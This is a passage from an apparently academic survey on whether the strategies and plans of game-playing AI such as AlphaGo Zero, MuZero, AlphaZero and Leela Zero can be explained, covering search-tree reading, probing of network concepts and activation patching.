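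A follower of Dennett can accept this result, though it may seem absurd because the table never evaluates a position or considers a reply. On Dennett's view, a strategy is a pattern in behaviour, and the table has the pattern because whoever filled it in copied the moves from AlphaGo Zero.

That is reasonable for strategies but not for plans. The table contains an answer for each later position, but those answers don't affect which move it gives now. "It played here because it is going to build a wall" would predict the later moves well but wrongly explain the present one. Intervening on the two systems would also distinguish them. Changing one table entry changes only one move, but if a network uses the same component to recognise weak groups everywhere, removing that component would change its moves in many positions. We can't determine from ordinary games alone, however many we have, which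 kind of system produced them.

### Can anyone explain the moves?

Some philosophers have asked whether the moves of Go programs can be explained at all. Park's *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (2022) examines the suspicion that DeepMind made its programs harder to explain when it replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with a single network.

The suspicion rests on an analogy with human reasoning. AlphaGo's policy network proposed candidate moves, which resembles abduction, the inference that generates hypotheses. Its value network evaluated the resulting positions, which resembles inference to the best explanation, which selects the best of those hypotheses. For example, in one position against Fan Hui, the policy network gave one move a 60% probability and an invasion of the bottom right corner 35%, but the value network rated the invasion highest. Because the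 two jobs were separate, a person could in principle follow how AlphaGo reached a decision. AlphaGo Zero has only one network, so its decisions should be harder to follow. And since DeepMind chose to merge the networks, it made the program less explainable on purpose.

Park himself rejects most of this. The argument assumes that proposing moves disappeared along with the separate policy network, but a single network could both propose moves and evaluate positions. An anonymous reviewer objected further that DeepMind's intention to merge the networks doesn't imply that it intended to make the program less explainable, which may have been a side effect. Park prints this objection and says he cannot answer it.

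Park still thinks the suspicion is partly justified. Silver and colleagues reported that merging the networks slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction, though it raised playing strength by around 600 Elo. Park interprets the lost accuracy as a weakening of abduction and suggests that researchers consider separating the networks again.

The best reply is that this accuracy measures how well the network predicts the moves of human professionals. A drop means that the network's guesses became slightly less human, which is different from becoming harder to explain. AlphaGo Zero also still has separate policy and value outputs, which a person can compare just as in the Fan Hui position. The merger combined only the internal computations that lead to them.

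In earlier work, Park asked whether AlphaGo has any strategy at all. He doesn't assume that every game contains one, and he requires a real interplay between strategy and tactics. He thinks the idea applies to AlphaGo Master, the version that beat top professionals 60 to 0 online, because its self-play games often contain large-scale sacrifices. He reports that the hardest part was determining when such a sacrifice began and ended. We would expect this difficulty with a program that has no explicit subgoals, because the observer has to decide where to draw those boundaries.

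On a more pessimistic view, more accurate models are usually harder to explain, and superhuman Go programs are an extreme case. Go would then be a less promising field for explanation than most, whichever philosophical theory of explanation we adopt. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) gives this view some support from the practice of Go. A program can supply a winning probability, perhaps a score estimate, and a predicted line of play, but no explanation of why it chose the move.

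However, the trade-off is a tendency and doesn't rule out explaining a particular move. If a program doesn't start a ladder because a white stone breaks it, "that stone breaks the ladder" is a short explanation a beginner can check on the board. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) also set out to explain a Go network in a form people can learn from. Park adds that an explanation is always for someone, and one that a professional can use may be useless to a novice.

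Egri-Nagy and Törmänen find that the program's output helps most when a person could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often, they write, the program chooses a move by its superior judgement of the whole board, which is hard to explain in human terms.

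## What does the search tree show of the agent's plan?

When a Go program displays a winning probability and a predicted line of play, it takes both from its search tree. The tree also determines the move, so it records part of what caused the choice. An observer who has only the finished games must guess at that cause.

### What a finished tree records

Suppose Black is to move, White has a weak group on the right side, and AlphaGo Zero has just run 1,600 simulations. For each move in each position the search added, the tree stores a prior, a visit count and an average value. The entries for Black's first move might look like the following invented numbers, which fit the selection formula with $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$.

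| Black's move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the way to the centre | 0.40 | 960 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Invade a corner | 0.35 | 320 | 0.17 | 58.5% |
| Push along the side | 0.05 | 300 | 0.21 | 60.5% |
| Capture two stones | 0.20 | 20 | −0.16 | 42% |

The program plays the block, which has the most visits. To read the principal variation, we start with the block, take White's most visited reply, then Black's most visited answer, and so on until the tree ends. If 576 of the 960 simulations through the block continue with White running along the side, the search predicts that White will run. If only 15 continue with a white counterattack, the search considered the counterattack but rated it poorly for White.

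The tree also shows how the program rated the alternatives. It estimated that capturing the two stones would lower Black's chance of winning by 18 percentage points, while invading the corner would lower it by only 1.5. A reader who expected the capture can see that the program searched that move and how poorly it rated it. But the estimate for the capture comes from only 20 simulations. The search runs the fewest simulations on the moves it rates worst, so the largest drops in the table are also the least reliable.

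The push along the side has a slightly higher average value than the block, but the program plays the block. The network gave the push a low prior, so the search visited it less often, and with a longer search it might have overtaken the block. The program's preference for the block therefore comes from the network's first guess, and the tree doesn't show why the network made that guess.

### How quickly the evidence runs out

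The number of simulations falls with each move along the principal variation. If 60% of the visits follow the top move at every step, 1,600 simulations leave about 124 after five moves and about 10 after ten. Roughly four of those 10 are left for all the alternatives to the eleventh move, which may number more than 200. Past this point, the line is little more than a list of the moves to which the network assigns the highest probability.

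The numbers depend heavily on how forced the play is:

| Share of visits to the top move | After 5 moves | After 10 moves | After 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 124 | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 80% | 524 | 172 | 18 |
| 95% | 1,238 | 958 | 574 |

In a ladder, where nearly every move is forced, the top move could well get 95% of the visits at each step. Then 123 simulations would still follow the line after 50 moves, about as many as after five moves in the open position. The tree can therefore support a long reading of a tactical sequence, but only a short one of the quiet, whole-board play that people usually mean by strategy. A reader can check which case applies from the visit counts at each step.

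### One line among many

Even when the principal variation has many visits, it is only part of the reason for the move. In the 60% example, 124 of the block's 960 simulations follow the line to the fifth move. The other 87% leave it earlier, and each of them counts just as much toward the block's average value.

This can make the average misleading. Suppose Black is at 0.10 after White's best reply, which gets 60% of the visits, and at 0.35 after the other replies. The average is 0.20, so the display shows a 60% chance of winning, although Black's chance is only 55% if White replies well. An average of 0.20 could also come from a quiet position in which every reply leads to 0.20. The two situations call for different plans, and we can only tell them apart by looking further down the tree.

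The program may also drop this line on its next move. If Black blocks and White runs as expected, the next search keeps the 576 simulations below those two moves and adds 1,600 new ones, almost three times as many, which can easily lead to a different continuation. If White instead plays the counterattack, which has 15 visits, Black's next search starts almost from nothing. The principal variation is still a plan in the sense used here, since its later moves exist in the agent and influence the present choice.

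Each line also ends with a value from the network. The tree can show that Black blocks because most lines end in positions with values around 0.20, but not why those positions are good for Black, since the network gives only a single number for each.

### Neither a complete plan nor a single action

Baier and Kaisers argue in *Explainable Search* that this kind of record needs its own methods of explanation. Most earlier work on explaining agents tried to summarise an entire policy or to justify one decision. A search produces a tree of things that might happen from here, together with the agent's current best idea of how to deal with each of them, which is more than a single action but less than a solution to the whole task.

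They illustrate the difference with a chess tutor. A student who asks about a bishop move wants to know what could happen next, which possibilities the program examined, and how it compared them. A general account of how the program plays chess helps little, and learning that the upper left corner of the board most influenced the network's output helps little more. An agent without a search keeps no record of the possibilities it compared. It may have learned that one move is better than another, but the comparisons behind that result are lost in training.

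Baier and Kaisers list six research problems, and three of them bear directly on whether we can read a plan from a tree.

The best explanation of an agent's move may lie in moves that the search never tried. In an example from Baier and Kaisers, a student asks why the tutor's move is so timid when Black could capture the queen. The capture leads to such an obviously bad exchange that the network steered the search away from it, so the tree contains no analysis of it. This can easily happen with AlphaGo Zero's selection formula. In the table above, the block's value and exploration bonus add up to about 0.22 at the end of the search. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 would have reached only 0.04, so the search would never have visited it. Baier and Kaisers suggest running a second search that is forced to examine the capture and comparing the two results. The second search may also find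 that the student was right.

A student may ask why a chess program acting as a tutor has stopped attacking a rook and turned to the centre. Baier and Kaisers conclude from such questions that an explanation should be a conversation that continues as the plans change. Each tree records the search from only one position, so an answer has to compare trees from different moves. The program may have changed its plan because the opponent made an unexpected reply, or because further simulations corrected an earlier estimate.

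A full explanation has to cover both the positions the search reached and the network's evaluation of them. Baier and Kaisers imagine an agent that points out surprising results, such as a move the network rated poorly but the search found to be best. The agent would then explain both the network's initial rating and what is special about the position.

The other three problems concern the relationship with the user. The user should be able to correct the agent as well as learn from it, explanations should build on what the user already knows, and the agent should take the need to explain itself into account while it is still searching.

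In *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020), Baier and Kaisers began to address these problems for Connect Four and Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side. (MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search.) Their program first simplifies the tree, for instance to the principal variation and a few alternatives at each move. It then summarises what happens below each remaining move by counting how many simulations reach a situation people care about, such as a particular row of four discs or the loss of a particular piece.

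These summaries come closer to a strategy than the principal variation does, because they combine all the simulations below a move. If Black builds a wall facing the centre in 70% of the simulations after the block and in 20% after the corner invasion, "Black blocks to build a wall" has some support, even if no single line is reliable. But a person has to define "wall" before the program can count walls, so the method can't find an aim that nobody thought to look for. A high count also doesn't prove that the wall matters, since it could be a side effect of moves that score well in the search for another reason. And since AlphaGo Zero's simulations usually stop long before the end of the game, the count misses any wall that would be built later.

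Baier and Kaisers also note that two runs of the same search on the same position can build different trees and even choose different moves. AlphaGo Zero's search can vary this way because it rotates or reflects the board at random before each evaluation. A line that appears in only one of ten runs would be weak evidence of what the agent generally intends. Anyone who wants to quote a principal variation as the agent's plan should therefore repeat the search, which is an easy check.

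### Cutting a tree down to its informative parts

A tree of 1,600 positions is too big to read, and somebody has to decide which parts to keep. Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, propose a rule based on how widely the search spread its visits. They treat the visit shares at each position as probabilities and compute their entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a whole subtree is

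$$H(s) = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a + \sum_a p_a\, H(s_a)$$

where $p_a$ is the share of visits that went to move $a$ and $s_a$ is the position after it. The first term measures the spread at the present move. The second adds the entropy of each later subtree, weighted by how often the search went there. In the table of Black's moves, the first term is about 1.44 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between 2.7 equally likely moves. A line in which every move gets all the visits has an entropy of zero, however long it is.

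This number can already support simple explanations. If the recommended move has a thin subtree with low entropy, the program predicted with fairly high confidence how play would continue. If the subtree is broad, the move keeps many options open. Bustin and Goldman also suggest comparing each new tree with the matching part of the previous one. A large difference would show that events had departed from the earlier search's predictions, which is one way to detect the changing plans that Baier and Kaisers describe.

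To shrink a tree, they remove whole subtrees so as to make the following score as large as possible:

$$H(\text{tree}) - \beta \log_2(|A|)\, n$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions left, $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping a position. Removing a subtree always lowers the total penalty, but it can either raise or lower the entropy because it changes how visits are distributed among the remaining moves. A tree with 100 positions has about $2^{100}$ possible sets of removals, too many for the program to try, so it ranks promising removals and carries them out one after another.

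Bustin and Goldman tested this on an AlphaZero-type agent that drives a simulated car and has seven actions, such as braking hard or moving left. The results below are for merging onto a highway, averaged over 204 to 250 trees per setting. They come from the version that stops at the first removal that fails to improve the score. $\beta$ is given as a fraction of the value at which the full tree scores zero, and the main line is the path with the highest probability.

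| Price of a position | Positions removed | Main line shortened by | Second choice's line shortened by | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 9% | 21% | 0% | +1% |
| One half | 30% | 48% | 12% | −1% |
| Full | 63% | 75% | 4% | −31% |

With the size penalty halved, the method removes almost a third of the tree and hardly any of the entropy. But it also shortens the main line by nearly half, while the line that starts with the second-best action loses much less. This is a drawback if we want to know the agent's plan, because the method keeps the positions where the search did not clearly favour one move, and a plan may consist mostly of moves that were clear favourites. A ladder is again the clearest case. Its forced moves add almost no entropy and take up many positions, so removing them improves the score, although they are the whole reason for playing the first move.

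To show a plan, it would make more sense to keep the whole main line and use entropy to choose which side branches to show with it. Bustin and Goldman describe the reduced trees as raw material for explanations. The driving agent also had little training and its trees had only 100 positions, so the percentages may be quite different for a strong Go program.

In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) try to explain the search with additional data from common extensions of the algorithm. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a system in which a language model answers users' questions using the record of the search.

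### MuZero's tree has no boards in it

We can at least play through AlphaGo Zero's principal variation on a real board, but the positions in MuZero's tree are hidden states, which need not match any board.

Schrittwieser and colleagues require only value equivalence, which means that planning in the model should lead to the same values as planning in the real environment. Two Go positions that differ by one irrelevant stone could share a hidden state without doing any harm. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a modest smoothness assumption, that minimising MuZero's training loss also minimises a measure of how far the model's values are from the real ones. This result applies to the policy that played the training games. It does not guarantee correct values for lines that this policy would avoid, and we often want to ask about those lines, for example what would have happened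 if White had replied elsewhere.

### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network meant to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. They did this for 9x9 Go; Gomoku, in which the first player to line up five stones wins; and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

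To test the model at a given depth, the researchers took a recorded game and encoded one of its positions as a hidden state. They then fed the model the moves the players had made, without showing it any further positions. After 1, 5, 10 or 20 moves, they decoded the hidden state into a picture of the board and compared it with the real position.

In the two board games, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few moves and blurry by the twentieth. Even when the team ran the model from the first move of a game to the last, the decoded boards still roughly matched the real game. The decoded images were less accurate in the Atari games, where small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout or the ghosts in Ms. Pacman blurred or disappeared, in some cases before the model had predicted anything. After five steps, the Atari predictions diverged from the real game, possibly because training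 ran the model only five steps ahead.

The errors were also generally larger in positions from the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly, than in the more familiar positions from its recent games. In Go and Gomoku, the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's.

The decoder may make MuZero look better at representing the board than it ordinarily is. The decoder's errors count in the joint training loss, so training pushes the hidden states to store the board, which ordinary MuZero isn't directly trained to do. Adding the decoder barely affected how well the agents played, but agents that play equally well can still have different hidden states. In Go, for example, the version with a decoder was 89 Elo points stronger than the one without, and in Breakout it scored 359 compared with 383 without. The networks were also very small, with two or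 three blocks of layers, and training used 16 to 18 simulations per move. Larger networks might predict further ahead.

### Moves after the end of the game

Guei and colleagues also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were accurate where the moves were legal. But some branches placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won, and the decoded boards in these branches were blurry. In one branch that continued, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so.

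The values were much more accurate than the pictures. The model's value still showed a win for Black after White's late five in a row. Over 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so these impossible branches have little effect on the choice of move. They are more of a problem for anyone who reads the tree, particularly near the end of a game, where they make up a growing share of it. We have to replay a line from MuZero's tree under the real rules, and cut it off at the first illegal move or at the end of the game, before treating it as a plan.

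### How a search can work with a faulty model

Guei and colleagues found that deeper search does harm in some games but not others, though we might expect harm in general if the model gets worse with depth. In Go and Gomoku, the agents played better the more simulations they had. Pong is easy enough that the number of simulations made no difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

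Their explanation is that the search averages the model's value estimates. Suppose the true value of a line is 0.3 and the model's estimates at four successive positions are 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Each estimate is wrong by 0.1 or 0.2, but their average is correct. The team measured such errors by comparing the values from the model's predicted states with those from the real positions. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors than single values, apparently because the model overestimated about as often as it underestimated.

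Averaging did not help in Pong, where the errors tended to go in the same direction. But they stayed within a limited range, and if the model overrates every move by the same amount, the best move still ranks highest.

Guei and colleagues also argue mathematically that a search can still converge on the best move when the errors average out to zero. They assume that the errors do average out, based on their measurements, but don't prove it. Those measurements followed games that were actually played, but the side branches of a search tree contain less familiar moves, where the errors may be larger and cancel less well.

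Averaging over many simulated lines reduces the effect of prediction errors on MuZero's choice of move, but a principal variation is a single line, so nothing cancels the errors in its tenth predicted position. MuZero can therefore choose a good move for sound reasons overall while the line we read from its tree is wrong in detail.

### Does MuZero plan with its model at all?

*What model does MuZero learn?* reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In its experiments, the learned model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate a given policy correctly, which is the task that training prepares it for. The paper speculates that the model may mainly help by giving the network a richer way to represent policies and values, much as extra computation might help a model-free agent. The search itself would then add only limited improvements.

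That would weaken any reading of MuZero's tree as a plan, since the later moves would matter less to the choice than they appear to. But the Go results of Guei and colleagues count against applying this view to every game. An agent that plays better with a larger tree must be getting something useful from the extra positions, even if some are blurry. The sceptical view is more plausible for Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where very large trees made play worse.

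## Which strategic concepts does the trained network represent?

To explain the values in AlphaZero's search tree, we have to look inside the network. A chess player might explain their judgment of a position by pointing to an exposed king or an extra pawn. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for such ideas in the network's activations. The team came mostly from DeepMind and Google Brain and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

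### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

The team defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation formula. These include scores for material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety, threats and space, as well as a total score. The team programmed another 116 concepts, such as whether a side still has both bishops, and many details of pawn structure.

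The AlphaZero network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block produces 16,384 activations. For every concept, the team fitted a separate probe to each block at many stages of training. The probe's estimate of the concept is

$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ contains the block's activations, $\mathbf{w}$ has one weight for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns this sum into a probability. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. A probe of this kind can only add up a small share of the activations, so it has little room to work out king safety by itself.

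For concepts with a numerical score, the probes trained on 100,000 positions from human games, and the team tested them on 30,000 others. They measured success with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

The team ran two controls to help interpret the scores. They fitted probes on the raw input, because if a concept is just as easy to read from the board as from the activations, we can't learn what the network computes from the concept's score. They also fitted probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept, to check that a probe with 16,384 activations can't fit just any target.

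### What the probes found

Stockfish's total score was surprisingly easy to read after the network's tenth block. From step 64,000 of the million training steps onwards, the probes reached an $r^2$ above 0.75, so their typical error was less than half the usual spread of the scores. Before step 16,000, they could hardly read the score at all.

The probes were poor at predicting how many of a side's pawns stand on the same colour of square as its only bishop. Chess players care about this number because such pawns get in the bishop's way. The $r^2$ was low even at the best block and stage of training, and for a few other concepts it stayed near zero throughout. Most of the failures concerned pawns. AlphaZero may not compute these concepts, or it may spread them over more activations than the probe can use under its limit on weights. That limit probably affects pawn concepts most, because there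 are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

Stockfish's material score was easiest to read with a linear probe in an early block of the trained network, and much harder in later blocks. The network may discard the score after using it in an intermediate calculation, or the later blocks may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Among the positions where the probe for the total score was furthest off, it was too favourable to White in 12. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway, so its network has to evaluate such positions as they stand.

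### When concepts begin to predict the value

A readable concept may still have nothing to do with how the network judges a position. The team therefore fitted a second model, which predicts the network's value from the concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ contains the concept scores that Stockfish computes from the board, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. The size of each weight shows how closely the network's value follows the corresponding concept.

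As a separate check, Kramnik looked at 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, and described how the versions differed. He did this before seeing any of the results above.

| Versions | Weights in the fitted model | Kramnik's impression of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | Material matters from 16,000 steps; king safety, mobility and threats from 32,000 | Has a solid grasp of material, where the earlier one loses it in exchanges |
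| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | King safety, mobility and threats in use | Understands king safety better and sacrifices material for long-term attacks |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Values of individual pieces approach those in chess books | Knows which attacks will fail, so it can accept a sacrifice and defend |

The two accounts agree well on the order, with material first and king safety later. Space, the control of squares in the centre, became useful to the model only late in training and had a fairly low weight.

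Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the team had the versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. This is weak evidence for his idea, because quiet openings produce more draws, and draws shrink the measured gap whatever the players have learned.

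### The openings

AlphaZero's preferred openings changed quickly at about the same time. Until 25,000 training steps, its policy gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. By 60,000 steps, it had settled on familiar ones. By contrast, almost all recorded human games from before 1800 begin with a two-square advance of the king's pawn, and openings became more varied over the following centuries.

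The opening moves AlphaZero prefers can depend on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Two networks gave probabilities of 93% and 89% to the Berlin defence, in which Black develops the other knight. The other two gave 89% and 86% to challenging the bishop with a pawn. In opening theory, the two replies are about equally good, so neither preference is a mistake. But a description of how one network plays this opening would be wrong about a network from the other pair, even though all four were trained the same way.

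### Does the network use what a probe can read?

The main objection to drawing conclusions about play from probes is that a probe can detect information the network doesn't use. Suppose a network computes its policy and value from activations that track material, while another activation tracks king safety perfectly but affects neither output. A probe would read king safety without error, yet changing that activation would not change any move. McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

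Their own results show that a probe can read a concept from a network that hasn't learned to use it sensibly. A simple count of one side's pieces can be read from the raw input, and even an untrained network passes this information along, so the probe can find it at every block and every stage of training.

King safety and the total score become easier to read from the network as training goes on. I think this is a good reason to expect some connection with play, since it would be odd for training to build up information that the network doesn't use. But the information could be a by-product of something else the network computes. In human games, for example, an exposed king usually has few pawns in front of it, so a probe could predict king safety fairly well from a network that only counted those pawns.

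The model that predicts the value also leaves this question open, because its concept scores come from Stockfish rather than from AlphaZero's activations. King safety would have the same weight in the model even if the network responded to missing pawns instead.

Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Reykjavik University, 2024), found only a moderate correlation between how well probes read a concept and how important that concept is to the agent. Ranking concepts by how easily probes can read them is therefore a poor guide to which ones are important to the agent.

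### Represented and used: the case of Hex

One way to address the objection is to test whether the agent can act on a concept as well as represent it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They chose nine patterns that players learn from strategy guides. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

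For each concept, the team trained probes on artificial boards with and without the pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They also built 100 test boards per concept. On the boards for helpful patterns such as the bridge, the agent wins if it answers an attack on the pattern correctly and loses otherwise.

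By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all the helpful patterns, and probes could detect them in the network. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Probes detected these less well, and in a quarter of the tests the trained agent still wasted a move on one. Like the detours it takes in won positions, these wasted moves don't matter if it still wins.

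The agent began to use the concepts before probes could detect them in the network. The search passed the tests first, probably because it can find the right reply to an attack on a bridge by trying out moves. The network's policy passed them later, as training taught it to copy the search's choices. A concept can therefore shape the agent's play even when it is missing from the network.

The probes also detected the same pattern best in different layers, depending on its role. They worked best in the final layers when completing the pattern would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it would only help later. Probing only the final layers could therefore underestimate how well the network represents the long-term concepts that matter most for strategy.

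These tests still don't show that a representation affects the agent's moves, because the team did not change the activations to see whether the agent would mishandle a bridge. The team also notes that one simpler rule, "interrupt the opponent's chain when it is about to win", could explain success on all the boards with helpful patterns.

### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

In 2023, researchers used activation patching to find out how Leela Zero evaluates ladders. Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero receives no information about ladders as input, so its network has to infer them from the stones.

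The researchers made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of the same ladder with Black to move, but one has an extra white stone that breaks it. Without search, the network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 40% on the first board and 3% on the second. They then patched activations from the second board into the first and calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{works}}}{\log p_{\text{broken}} - \log p_{\text{works}}}$$

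An effect of 0% means that the patch made no difference, and 100% means that the network treated the ladder as broken.

Leela Zero's network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every intersection on the board. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five blocks had an effect of 80%, which corresponds to a drop in the ladder move's probability from 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 16%. The patch changed 1,805 of the network's roughly 3.7 million block activations, so a very small part of the network carries most of the information about whether the ladder works.

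Channel 118 also carries that information about as early as the network's structure allows. Each block can pass information at most two intersections in any direction, so a stone eight intersections away can't influence the ladder move before the fourth block. Five blocks cover only about ten intersections, so a ladder that runs across the whole board must also depend on later parts of the network.

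Several other findings limit what we can conclude:

- Channel 118 does not recognise ladders. When the researchers moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel hardly did. It seems to signal that a stone stands in a certain direction, and other parts of the network decide whether this matters.
- The researchers could not fully explain how the signal arises. They identified 154 places in the first four blocks that contribute to it, but together these reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect.
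- The result applies to ladders that run in one of the four diagonal directions. The other three appear to have similar channels of their own.
- The test boards used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse.

A person who understands ladders can follow one of any length in any direction. Leela Zero's network seems to have learned something narrower that works in the cases that come up often in its games. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo, another program of this type, also often mishandled ladders.

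In the same work on Leela Zero, the researchers found from the network's weights that activity on the third row from the bottom of the board raises the probability of passing, which nobody could have predicted from knowledge of Go. They tested this by setting up a position whose best moves lay on that row and then rotating it. The four rotations are equivalent in Go, but the network gave passing two to three times as much probability when the best moves were on the third row from the bottom. The finding passes the tests of prediction and causation, but it describes a quirk of the network that is unrelated to strategy.

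They also applied the network's policy output to activations from earlier blocks, a method called the logit lens. The most likely moves stood out by the tenth block, but the output as a whole resembled the final policy only after the thirtieth. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later paper on a chess network, notes that this work used the method only to measure how far the outputs diverge. That measurement shows roughly when the network settles on a move, but not which concepts produce the choice.

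### Newer work

Causal tests have since become more detailed in chess. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines how an eight-block transformer handles knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The paper measures how much each attention head, a component that moves information between parts of the input, affects the move scores. As the skill level rises, the heads that matter for forks lie deeper in the network, even though its weights stay the same. Where a network handles a concept can therefore depend on the skill level at which it plays.

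In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) looked for Go concepts without examining a network's internals. They had language models write short programs that check a position for some property, such as which side has more stones in groups with only one or two liberties. They kept a property if it occurred more often in positions KataGo rated as winning than in those it rated as losing. They then explained a move by listing properties that tend to appear after that move but not after a weaker alternative.

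Each explanation is tested by applying its properties to 24 new positions: eight that follow the good move, eight that follow the weaker one, and eight in which a later mistake followed the good move. The score is the lowest accuracy among the three groups. In Go, the best language model averaged 0.31 with this method and 0.16 without it.

The improvement is real, but the scores are low. By my calculation, a property that was true or false at random in each position would average about 0.35. Real properties can score lower because they often have the same value on similar boards, so they miss the later mistake. It is evidently much easier to find a property that correlates with good play in general than one that explains a particular move. Press and Golubev also say that their method isn't meant to reproduce the engine's reasoning, so even a perfect score wouldn't show which concepts KataGo's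 network uses.

### From concepts to a strategy

If future experiments showed that AlphaZero's network represents king safety, mobility and material, and that all three influence its moves, we would know what the network takes into account. We would still need to know its aims, its priorities and the order in which it does things.

A network can represent king safety without favoring attacks on the king. It might use the same information to keep its own king safe, to decide when to exchange queens, or only to estimate who is winning.

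Priorities are easier to study, because the weights in the model of AlphaZero's value look like a list of them, averaged over a large set of positions. If material had a weight of 0.6 and king safety 0.3, the network would, on average, give up one unit of material for more than two units of king safety. But a strategy needs priorities that depend on the situation, such as "sacrifice material for an attack only if the defending pieces are far away". One fixed weight for each concept can't represent this condition, even if the network follows it consistently.

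The AlphaZero training runs suggest that this gap matters in practice. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. Yet the four runs split evenly between a knight move and a pawn move in reply to the Ruy Lopez. A list of concepts shared by every run can't explain why the networks prefer different moves.

Each concept in these studies is a property of a single position, so detecting concepts does not show that the network planned a sequence of steps. For example, Black might block a weak group in order to build a wall. Probes might detect "weak group" in the position before the block and "wall" in a position 20 moves later, but they would detect the same two concepts if Black had built the wall by accident. To show that the wall was part of a plan, researchers would have to find a representation of it in the network's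 activations before Black has played any of the wall's stones, and then show that removing that representation changes the decision to block.

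## Can people learn strategies from the network that they did not know?

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already defined, so McGrath and colleagues' probes could not find an idea that chess players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same kind of network for ideas that have no name. They looked for properties of a whole series of moves, then tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters, all former or current world champions.

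### Do AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack?

The team first compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions of each kind through AlphaZero's network, put a layer's activations into a matrix with one row per position, and computed the matrix's rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, so two activations that always rise and fall in proportion count once.

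| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have about 5% more independent directions than human games in layer 19, the last of the network's main layers, although their inputs vary slightly less. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games don't. They searched for such concepts in layer 19 and in layer 23, which belongs to the policy output.

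However, the extra directions may only reflect new combinations of pieces, with no useful idea behind them. Suppose the input is two numbers that record whether piece A and piece B are on certain squares, and a layer copies these and includes a third number that is 1 only if both pieces are there. A set of positions, some with A alone and some with B alone, has rank 2 in both the input and the layer. Adding a position with both pieces leaves the input's rank at 2 but raises the layer's rank to 3.

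### A direction that separates two lines of play

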